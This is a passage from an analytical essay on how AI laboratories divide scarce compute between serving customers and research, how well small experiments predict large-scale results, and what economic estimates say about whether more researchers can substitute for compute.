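In the example, R&D was due 180 of the 300 units, or 60 per cent, so a fleet a third below plan would mean about 56 per cent less for R&D. With an even split like OpenAI's in 2025, a fleet 10 per cent below plan would mean 20 per cent less for R&D. If R&D gets two thirds, as at Anthropic, the same shortfall would mean 15 per cent less. R&D therefore becomes more exposed to a shortage as serving takes up more of the fleet.

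A company that plans to grow fast is more exposed to a supply shortfall, because the chips it already has make up less of its planned fleet. The company in the example received half of the 200 new units it expected and ended up a third below plan. If it had planned to grow by only half, adding 50 units, and received 25 of those, it would have been 17 per cent below plan.

Compute for R&D still grows under the shortage, from 70 units to 80, so a company in this position wouldn't have to cancel experiments it could already run. But near-frontier experiments need more compute as the largest models grow, so 80 units may support fewer of them than 70 did a year earlier.

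The company could also spread the shortage equally by cutting both R&D and users by a third. R&D would then get 120 units instead of 180, and users 80 instead of 120. Protecting R&D completely would leave users with 20 units, fewer than the 30 they had at the start. Few companies would cut paying customers that far, so R&D will normally bear some of a shortage this severe.

### How companies treat their users in practice

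In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least two thirds of its compute budget on R&D rather than giving users full priority, although it says in its prospectus that it has "consistently" had more demand from customers than compute. Its revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was only 2.3 times as high.

Turning customers away was expensive. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in almost $7. Moving a tenth of the R&D compute to customers would have increased serving capacity by a quarter and, at the same average rate, brought in about $4 billion more in six months. The actual gain would have been smaller, because the customers with the most valuable uses had probably bought access already. Still, Anthropic evidently thought its R&D was worth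 a lot of lost sales. According to thezvi, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

Anthropic also ordered much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knew how quickly demand would grow. It may have given customers a small share partly because it had planned for fewer of them. It describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it could presumably have changed the split, but it doesn't disclose how it decides what each use gets.

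Google first decides how much of its compute Google DeepMind can have. Google told investors in February 2026 that just over half of its machine learning compute would go to its cloud business that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The cloud business serves Gemini to companies and rents chips to outside customers. Google DeepMind shares the rest with services such as ad selection. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind's work, including serving its models, uses slightly under half of Google's total.

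One of the outside customers is Anthropic, which has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion for TPU capacity between April 2026 and July 2033. When Hassabis spoke of having to balance serving with training, he was therefore talking about the chips left after Google had promised others to a rival laboratory. Google could have kept more chips for its own researchers, so some of the scarcity at Google DeepMind comes from Google's decision to sell compute, although the worldwide shortage makes that decision more harmful to research.

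Google's users had to wait as well. PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* reports that on 25 February 2026 Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio product, guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a "single digit %" every day. He can't have meant this as a long-term rate, since even 1 per cent a day would make the gap about 38 times as large within a year. His guess still fits Hassabis's statement to CNBC that month that the effect on deployment was certain and the effect on research was small.

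A company can also avoid the choice by renting more chips. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI) with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI put the price of this and part of a second data centre at up to $15 billion a year. By October the agreement had grown to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. Anthropic says that compute it buys at short notice usually costs more per unit. This capacity is also less secure than what Anthropic gets through long-term contracts, because from early 2027 either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

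Renting chips gives a company more compute, but the owner can't use those chips while they are rented out. SpaceXAI had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and Colossus 1, which it rented out, was roughly half of that. Expanding its other site may have made up for the loss, but for a time SpaceXAI had fewer chips for its own research than it could have had.

Raising prices is another way to limit demand. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, but AI companies did not always pass such increases on to customers. In September, Anthropic said its new Opus 5.5 model cost customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, partly because of a lower price and partly because the model was more efficient. Companies probably find it hard to charge more because customers can switch to a competitor's model. A company that keeps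 prices low and reserves chips for research has to leave some demand unmet.

Some of the compute that serves users can't be moved to research. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on machines that OpenAI doesn't control, and Epoch AI estimates that this capacity may be as large as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

### Outbidding other buyers

A laboratory can get more chips during a global shortage if other buyers end up with fewer. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute operating worldwide, according to Epoch AI, which counts both rented and owned chips and measures them in H100 equivalents.

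| Laboratory | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These estimates add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but data centres take time to install new chips. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were running and the five laboratories had 38 per cent of them. If it is six months, about 12 million were running and the laboratories had 51 per cent. Epoch AI thinks the true share was probably under half. Uses for the rest of the chips included recommendation systems for social media, models from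 smaller companies, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Rapid growth at one company is therefore weak evidence that memory was plentiful, because the company may have bought a larger share of a limited supply. Anthropic could afford to do this, with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's growth.

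Cloud companies have already promised much of the remaining compute to other customers under long-term contracts, and a laboratory that wants it before those contracts end has to buy those customers out. The leading laboratories also bid against one another, so one of them can lose out even when the group as a whole gets more compute.

In a simple example from Epoch AI of how long this can continue, two laboratories start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the total triples. They double their share in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. If a shortage slowed growth in the world's total to 2.5 times a year and the two laboratories still quadrupled their fleets every year, they would reach 80 per cent after three years. At first, the shortage would raise prices for these two laboratories and leave smaller buyers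 without chips.

The laboratories could not keep quadrupling their compute for long after that. Epoch AI estimates that to sustain that pace, the world would have to more than double its investment in AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Without that investment, the laboratories' compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips, because there would be few other buyers left to outbid.

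## Which ideas need testing at large scale

Hassabis's argument about research rests on how often small tests mislead researchers. Several teams have studied this since 2025, and how often it happens depends heavily on the kind of idea being tested.

### From a small run to a large one

Researchers usually start by training two small models, one with the new idea and one without, and comparing their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the idea looks promising, they repeat the comparison at several larger sizes, a series known as a scaling ladder. They fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results and use it to predict the loss at the size they care about. If the predicted loss is low enough, they do a large run to confirm it.

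A common form of the law, which Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use as their starting point, is:

loss = A ÷ C^α + E

C is the compute, and E is the loss that remains however much compute the laboratory uses. A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows.

Suppose a frontier run takes 10,000 units of compute, and two competing methods both have E = 1.5. The established method has A = 1.0 and α = 0.10. The new one has A = 1.1 and α = 0.12, so it starts out worse but improves faster as compute increases.

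| Compute | Loss, established method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | 2.600 |
| 10 | 2.294 | 2.334 |
| 100 | 2.131 | 2.133 |
| 1,000 | 2.001 | 1.980 |
| 10,000 | 1.898 | 1.864 |

The curves cross at about 117 units. A researcher who tested only at 1 unit would discard the new method, even though the established method would need 2.4 times as much compute to match it in the frontier run. A researcher who tested at 1, 10 and 100 units would see the gap shrink from 0.100 to 0.040 to 0.002 and could predict the crossing. But the prediction requires an accurate fit. If the new method's α were 0.11, the curves would not cross until about 14,000 units, and the established method would perform better in the frontier run.

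The reason to put up with this uncertainty is the saving. The compute for one frontier run buys ten runs at a tenth of its size or a thousand at a thousandth. A ladder of 1, 10 and 100 units costs 111 units, so one frontier run would pay for 90 such ladders. (Size here means compute. Researchers usually increase parameters and training text together, so a model with a tenth of the parameters takes only about a hundredth of the compute.)

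### Speed-ups that shrink as models grow

Most laboratories have used the optimiser AdamW, a version of Adam, to turn gradients into weight changes. The inventors of rival optimisers have often claimed that theirs are up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten rivals with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

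Many of the claims rested on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Correcting the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, made AdamW up to twice as fast in one widely copied recipe. When every optimiser was tuned separately, the best rivals were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, a model trained with Muon, one of the fastest rivals, scored 67.0 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 67.2 for AdamW. Extrapolating the fitted curves suggests that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. If that is right, a laboratory that relied on small tests would switch optimisers and end up with a worse model.

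Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that optimisers such as Muon lose their speed advantage over AdamW in larger models because of poorly scaled settings rather than model size. In their tests, Muon and two similar optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the settings followed a scaling rule called µP. When the settings did not scale correctly, the advantage soon disappeared.

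A model's width is the number of values each layer passes on. Each value in a layer is a sum over the values in the layer before it, so wider models add up more terms, and a learning rate that suits a narrow model can change a wide one's outputs far too much. The µP rule rescales the starting weights and the learning rate so that one training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. With Adam, for example, a layer with eight times as many inputs gets an eighth of the learning rate.

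Researchers can then find the best settings on small models and use them on a large one. Trying 50 learning rates in runs that each need a thousandth of the compute uses 5 per cent of the compute of one large run, while trying them at full size would take 50 large runs. *Towards a Principled Muon under µP* (2026) traces the technique to work from 2021 and lists later extensions to deeper models and other optimisers. But Qiu and colleagues found that, for some optimisers, the best learning rate still changed with model width until they added further corrections.

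Small errors in the settings matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2 per cent change in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent change in compute, so slightly wrong settings can easily hide a real speed-up or create a false one.

The two teams' results are hard to reconcile. Wen and colleagues also predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, but they report checking the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they could find, a difference equivalent to perhaps 2 per cent of the compute. If the prediction was less accurate for Muon, Muon would look slower than it is. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon, which shows that the method works at that size but not how much faster it is than AdamW.

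Stopping tests early is also a risky way to save chips. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in a run, when the learning rate falls towards its final value. They recommend comparing only finished models.

### Gains that grow with compute

Some ideas help large models more than small tests suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. To match the performance that a transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a lower loss, meaning better performance, the ratio was 29, and at the compute levels of 2017 it was about 77. For 2023, the paper estimates that switching to even an early form of the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

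These figures may explain a puzzle about past progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 100 on small models and about 3,360 at 2023 compute levels, with most of the latter coming from the transformer.

The extrapolation is very long, however. Training their largest model, which had 29 million parameters, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. That is less than 1/100,000 of the compute they assume for 2023, so a slightly different exponent for the LSTM would change the result a lot.

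Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could make such ideas harder to discover as well as harder to benefit from. The transformer only partly supports this conclusion. It was already almost eight times as efficient in the smallest comparison, so a laboratory with very few chips would still have chosen it, but would have underestimated how good it was. An idea that makes small models worse and large ones better would be much easier to miss. The paper raises that possibility but doesn't give an example.

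*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only as far as the available training compute allows. A laboratory short of chips would then gain nothing from further discoveries until it had more compute.

Small tests misled researchers about how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a scaling law in 2020 that favoured bigger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. The two rules give similar results in the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, if developers followed the older rule, they were using 3.7 times as much compute as necessary by 2023. Later studies attribute the error partly to the small size of the models and partly to avoidable mistakes,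 such as leaving some parameters out of the count.

Other work has had similar problems. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling laws hard to reproduce, and unreliable when built from small models.

Improvements can also overlap. The transformer and several later changes to it together gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, whereas multiplying the gains that Gundlach and colleagues had measured separately would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain. A laboratory therefore cannot test ten ideas separately and assume it knows their combined effect.

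### Failures and skills that small models do not show

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 published changes to the transformer. The researchers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model at Tencent with each change, using the same 23 billion tokens and settings each time, and compared its average score on 12 benchmarks with that of an unmodified model.

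To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the unmodified model three times with different random starting points. The standard deviation was 0.2 percentage points. Six of the 19 changes seemed to help, but with that many tests, a few will look good by luck. Only two, Softpick and HybridNorm, passed a stricter test that allows for this, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points.

The team then tried 12 of the changes on a model with 3 billion parameters. Training with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Two other changes also made training collapse at this size, but they had already lowered scores at 1.2 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each change individually, so better settings might have prevented any of the three failures.

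In the nine modified models that finished training, every change that had helped or hurt at the smaller size did the same at the larger size. But the seven that helped ranked in a very different order (a rank correlation of −0.27, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Small tests were therefore a decent way to discard bad ideas but a poor way to choose among good ones. The gains were so close to the noise that a larger test might not have chosen reliably either.

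Loss could also be misleading. One change raised it by only 2.4 per cent but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points, so a laboratory that tracked only loss would have thought the change nearly harmless.

None of this took many chips by the standards of a big company. A run at 1.2 billion parameters used eight chips for about 16 hours, or 128 chip-hours. A run at 3 billion parameters used 16 chips for about three days, or roughly 1,150 chip-hours. The larger run took about nine times as many chip-hours but exposed a failure that the smaller model had not shown. Finding a failure that appears only at a trillion parameters would take far more chip-hours.

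A small model is also of little use for testing an idea about a skill it doesn't have. Magnusson and colleagues used the scores of smaller models to predict which training data would make a billion-parameter model better at mathematics, and the predictions were barely better than chance.

Tests on small models also seemed unable to show which training data was better for programming until researchers changed the measure. Instead of counting correct programs, they recorded how much probability a model gave to the correct one. Even if a model never writes a working program, some training data can bring it closer to doing so than other data. With the new measure, tests on small models identified the better dataset about 80 per cent of the time. The same change didn't work for mathematics, so a laboratory can avoid a large test only if someone has found a good enough measure for the skill.

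### Choosing training data with small runs

Small tests have worked best for choosing training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters, with three random starting points each. They stopped most of the repeats early to save compute, and the project still took about 820,000 H100-hours. They could then compare every choice a researcher might have made using the small models with the results at a billion parameters.

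Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model about 80 per cent of the time, using roughly 2 per cent of the larger models' compute. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. These mistakes probably mattered less than one would expect from 60 wrong predictions, because datasets that are hard to tell apart tend to produce similar models. Some were presumably due to noise, as the larger models' scores could vary by up to 2 points between repeat runs.

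For some benchmarks, including a widely used test of general knowledge, results from small models led to the correct choice over 80 per cent of the time with 0.01 per cent of the compute, when the right measure was used.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to results from several model sizes. Surprisingly, none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. The curves seemed to cross often, but the crossings apparently changed few of the choices. Extrapolating the curves also adds errors.

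A better learning rate can improve the small tests further. In many companies, one team chooses the data using small models, and another then tunes the large model's settings to suit that data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the first team normally uses the same learning rate for every dataset, which favours the datasets suited to that rate. In one of their tests, a slight increase in the learning rate changed which of two datasets produced the better 125-million-parameter model.

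Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate far below normal. The resulting models perform poorly, but the ranking of the datasets is more reliable. With tiny steps, the result depends mostly on whether the data pushes the model in a useful direction. Larger steps add effects that depend on the step size and can reverse the ranking. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between results from small models and from fully tuned billion-parameter models rose above 0.95.

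*InfoLaw* (2026) predicts the loss itself, using a formula that accounts for the quality of the data and how often the model sees it. For new data mixtures and models of up to 7 billion parameters, its predictions were off by 0.15 per cent on average and 0.96 per cent at worst. By Qiu and colleagues' rule of thumb, those errors correspond to about 3 and 19 per cent of the compute. The average error is small enough for most decisions, but the worst one could hide a useful improvement.

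The effect of repeating data is less predictable. A laboratory that has run out of good text on a subject can train a model on the same text many times. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions of Wikipedia-based text than with 24. A model with 80 million parameters did much better with 24, probably because it memorised the text sooner. When the best choice depends on model size, a result can reverse even if the size only slightly more than doubles.

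All of these tests also used far less compute than frontier training runs. Going from 150 million to a billion parameters multiplies the compute by about 44. The largest models in *DataDecide* took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the trillion-parameter training run described earlier would take about 86,000 times as much. Companies may have private evidence about how well their choices hold up when compute increases that much, but the public experiments don't cover such a large increase.

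### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a shorter record of prediction than pre-training, and its tests are harder to shrink. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the problem, largely at Meta. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate, the share of its attempts that gave the right answer. They described its growth with an S-shaped curve:

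pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the method approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Methods can have different ceilings, so one that improves faster at first can end up with a lower pass rate. Suppose two methods start at a pass rate of 0.20 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half of its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.60 but takes 5,000 GPU-hours to reach half of its gain. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the first method leads by 0.35 to 0.31. The curves cross at 7,000 GPU-hours, and after 100,000 the second method leads by 0.58 to 0.49.

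Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches and longer answers both slowed the model's early progress but raised its final pass rate, so both would have looked bad in a short test. Other choices looked fine at first but made training unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

The team therefore compared individual choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then tested the combined recipe and variants of it in runs of 16,000, and finally trained one model for 100,000. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that final run closely predicted the second half. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the result at 45,000. Three repeats of the same recipe gave an error margin of about 0.02 on the ceiling, so the method cannot distinguish between two ideas whose ceilings differ by 0.01.

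Here too, an idea's value depended on the rest of the recipe. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early test. Once the other improvements were in place, the change made little difference to the same model, though it still helped the larger one.

These predictions extrapolate much less far than those for training data. The forecast for the largest run extended to only twice the compute, and the runs used to choose the recipe were about a sixth the size of the final one. Nobody has shown that a longer extrapolation would fail, but until someone shows that it works, a cautious laboratory will want fairly large tests. Suppose its main reinforcement learning run uses 50,000 chips for 80 days. A test with a sixth of that compute would need all 50,000 chips for about 13 days.

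The study used little compute by comparison. With the chips it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have repeated all 400,000 GPU-hours in under an hour, even if each of the newer chips in the study counts as three H100s. University researchers would have far too little compute to repeat the study.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives more reasons for caution. It also extended its runs to almost twice the compute used for fitting. Mathematics scores followed the forecast, but forecasts for programming and planning were less reliable. The paper notes that Khatri and colleagues had checked their predictions only on problems of the same kind as those in training. It also found that an S-shaped curve and a formula with no ceiling fit the early results about equally well, and that which one forecast better depended on what the model had trained on.

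*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) proposes one law for both phases of training. Its main data come from models with 20 to 680 million parameters, and it tests the law by predicting the results at each size from those at the other sizes. The predictions were also good for two further sizes, but both were within the same range. The paper warns that errors above 680 million parameters will be at least as large as its error at that size.

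The difficulty extends beyond language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that in the computer game Craftax, no single simple law described the best use of compute throughout training, even though the fitted laws were accurate. Reinforcement learning is hard to predict partly because the model generates its own training data, which changes as the model improves.

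### Sorting ideas by the size of test they need

No study has compared all of these kinds of idea, so the table below is a judgement based on this evidence. "Small" means up to a few per cent of the compute of the run the idea is for, and "large" means at least a tenth of it.

| Kind of idea | Test needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data | Small | Rankings mostly hold, at least up to a billion parameters |
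| Learning rate and similar settings | Small, then one larger check | Scaling rules such as µP carry them over fairly well |
| Small changes to the model's design | Small to discard bad ideas, larger to check stability | Harmful changes show up early, breakdowns may not |
| New optimisers | A ladder of several sizes | Researchers disagree about whether the speed-up shrinks |
| New kinds of model | A ladder, then a large run | The gain may grow with compute |
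| Training for skills that small models lack | A model big enough to have some of the skill | Scores near zero cannot rank ideas |
| Reinforcement learning methods | Large | Ceilings and instabilities show up late |
| The complete recipe for a new model | Large | Gains overlap, and changes can interfere with one another |

Hassabis's claim that researchers need many chips to test new ideas best fits the last four rows of the table. It fits training data least well, because a laboratory can often test ideas about data reliably with a tiny fraction of its chips. The table probably understates the need for large tests if companies' unpublished results at the frontier are worse than the public results on small models, and overstates it if companies have found better ways to extrapolate.

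The large tests also use most of the compute. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units for research and plans to use 10 on hundreds of small tests, 30 on medium-sized ones and 60 on six large runs. If a shortage reduces its compute by 17 units, it can keep all of the small and medium-sized tests by cancelling two of the large runs. It loses a third of its large tests but only 17 per cent of its compute. Cancelling every small test instead would free only 10 units, which is not enough to keep all six large runs.

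## Whether more or better researchers can make up for fewer experiments

A laboratory that has to cancel large tests can try to compensate with more or better researchers. More researchers can plan each experiment more carefully, and better ones can learn more from a small test or tell sooner which ideas will fail. How far this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate this elasticity for leading AI companies, and it reports two opposite answers from the same data.

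### A formula for research effort

Whitfill and Wu use a standard economic formula to combine research compute (K) and labour (L) into one quantity, research effort:

effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0, the scarcer input alone determines research effort, so adding more of the other has no effect. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is above 1, a laboratory could in principle do research with either input alone.

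Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, the weights are equal, and it increases its number of researchers tenfold without getting any more chips. At an elasticity of 2.58, ρ is 0.612, and 10^0.612 is about 4.1. The average of 1 and 4.1 is 2.55, and raising that to the power 1 ÷ 0.612 gives 4.6, so research effort rises to 4.6 times its original level.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 20% less compute | Extra labour that makes up for the cut |
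|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | no amount is enough |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.89 | 28% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.89 | 25% |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 0.90 | 22% |

The 0.7 figure is Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI offered it as a rough guide because it knew of no good estimate for AI research, according to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 note by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought.

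A 20 per cent cut in compute reduces research effort by 10 or 11 per cent at all three higher elasticities, so for a moderate shortage the weights matter more than which of those elasticities is right. If companies spend sensibly, an input's share of the cost is a fair guide to its weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' salaries. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the same cut reduces research effort by 14 per cent at an elasticity of one.

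The elasticity matters much more in a severe shortage. A laboratory that lost half its compute would need 1.6 times as many researchers to compensate at an elasticity of 2.58, twice as many at 1 and 2.7 times as many at 0.7. At 0.7, no number of researchers could make up for losing more than about 80 per cent of a laboratory's compute.

Hiring offsets a shortage only if the laboratory would not have hired the same people anyway. Leading laboratories were already doubling or tripling their staff every year, so an extra 25 per cent would have to come on top of that growth.

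### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. These cover 27 company-years, 11 of them from DeepMind. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of compute and labour, so that the elasticity determines how the mix changes with prices:

ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period. The more compute per employee companies bought in response, the higher the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2.58, a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads to about 28 per cent more compute per employee.

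One problem with this approach is that a large experiment in 2016 would be a tiny one in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments (E), not raw compute:

E = x × K ÷ T

T is the compute a company uses to train its models, and x is the gain from testing at a smaller scale. If a test at a thousandth of full size accurately predicts the full-size result, x is 1,000.

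An invented laboratory, with x set to 1, shows how much depends on this choice.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 200 |
| Wage | 1 | 1 |
| Price of a unit of compute | 1 | 0.5 |
| Research compute | 100 | 800 |
| Training compute | 100 | 800 |
| Research compute per researcher | 1 | 4 |
| Price of a near-frontier experiment | 100 | 400 |
| Near-frontier experiments per researcher | 0.01 | 0.005 |

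Compute per researcher quadrupled when the price of compute halved, so the elasticity of substitution is ln 4 ÷ ln 2, or 2, which implies that researchers can easily replace compute. But a near-frontier experiment needed eight times as much compute in year 2, so it cost four times as much even at the lower price. Experiments per researcher halved, which gives an elasticity of ln 2 ÷ ln 4, or 0.5, and implies that researchers are poor substitutes for experiments.

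The real data gave an elasticity of 2.58 for raw compute and −0.10 for near-frontier experiments. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu's allowance for errors in the data implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and from below zero to about 0.7 for experiments. The figure for manufacturing would just about fit within the range for experiments.

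The raw-compute estimate is the less stable of the two. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu say all their checks agree with the main results, but an elasticity of 0.89 would make compute and labour mild complements. Neither figure is clearly different from one. The estimates for experiments stay between −0.77 and 0.13.

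Much of the data is also rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu call their own findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with seven colleagues in September 2026. The paper suggests giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or simply asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

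Even a reliable estimate from these years might not apply to a sudden shortage. The companies had a decade to adjust as compute got cheaper, while a laboratory whose chips arrive late has a few months, hardly enough time to find and train good researchers.

### The missing figures for research compute

No company had published its research compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's was a third of its training compute each year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That would make a laboratory's research compute enough for only a third of one frontier-size run. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending in the same year implies enough for about nine such runs, if everything outside the final training runs counts as research. The training figure in the press report evidently included many experiments.

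This 27-fold difference does not affect the estimated elasticities if the ratio stayed the same over time. Multiplying every figure for research compute by 27 adds a constant to ln(K ÷ L) and leaves the slope unchanged. The ratio can also differ between companies without affecting the estimates, because Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant.

Both results could reverse if the ratio of research compute to training compute changed over time. If the invented laboratory had only 200 units of research compute in year 2, a quarter of its training compute, compute per researcher would have stayed at 1 although its price halved, an elasticity of zero. Experiments per researcher would have fallen eightfold while their price rose fourfold, an elasticity of 1.5. Researchers would then seem unable to replace compute but well able to replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a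 changing ratio could make their estimate for experiments "badly wrong", and no public figures show whether the ratio changed.

The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes and that training compute appears on both sides of the equation Whitfill and Wu fit. The estimate for experiments then depends only on how headcount varied with wages and compute prices at a given level of training compute, so it contains no independent information about how many experiments anyone ran.

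This also weakens one argument against the raw-compute version. Whitfill and Wu argue that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for training compute should not change the elasticity, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. However, they calculated research compute from training compute, so the elasticity could have changed a lot even if raw compute were the right input.

The effect of a shortage on a laboratory depends partly on how many full-size experiments it has the resources to run. A laboratory with enough for nine can lose two and still check its most important ideas at full scale, while one with enough for only a third of an experiment already relies entirely on smaller tests.

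### When training and research shrink together

The number of near-frontier experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, so a shortage that reduces both equally leaves it unchanged. A laboratory that plans to use 100 units of compute for its main training run and 900 for research can run nine experiments the size of the main run. With 20 per cent less of each, it has 80 and 720, which is still enough for nine. The laboratory learns as much about algorithms as it had planned, but applies it to a smaller model.

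If the laboratory protects the main run instead, it has 700 units left for research, or seven experiments. At an elasticity near zero, research effort falls by the full 22 per cent, and hiring does not help.

An equal cut therefore does no harm to research in the experiments version, which is also the version in which researchers are the worst substitutes for experiments. If raw compute is the right input, the same cut reduces research effort by about 10 per cent. Hassabis's argument is closer to the experiments version, because the scale at which researchers have to test ideas depends on the size of the main system.

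A laboratory may be unwilling to train a smaller model than it had planned if a rival has more chips. It would then keep its main training run as large as possible and take the chips from research, which would reduce the number of experiments.

### Whether automated researchers would run out of compute

Much of the interest in this elasticity comes from the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without any new chips. This might happen if AI systems, which already do part of the research at leading laboratories, could replace human researchers completely. A laboratory could then run as many copies as its chips allowed, and each improvement in algorithms would give it more or better copies. In Forethought's note, Davidson calls compute one of the strongest objections, because all those copies would need the same chips to test their ideas.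 He describes the note as rough and is less confident than usual in its conclusions.

Whitfill and Wu model the improvement of algorithms as:

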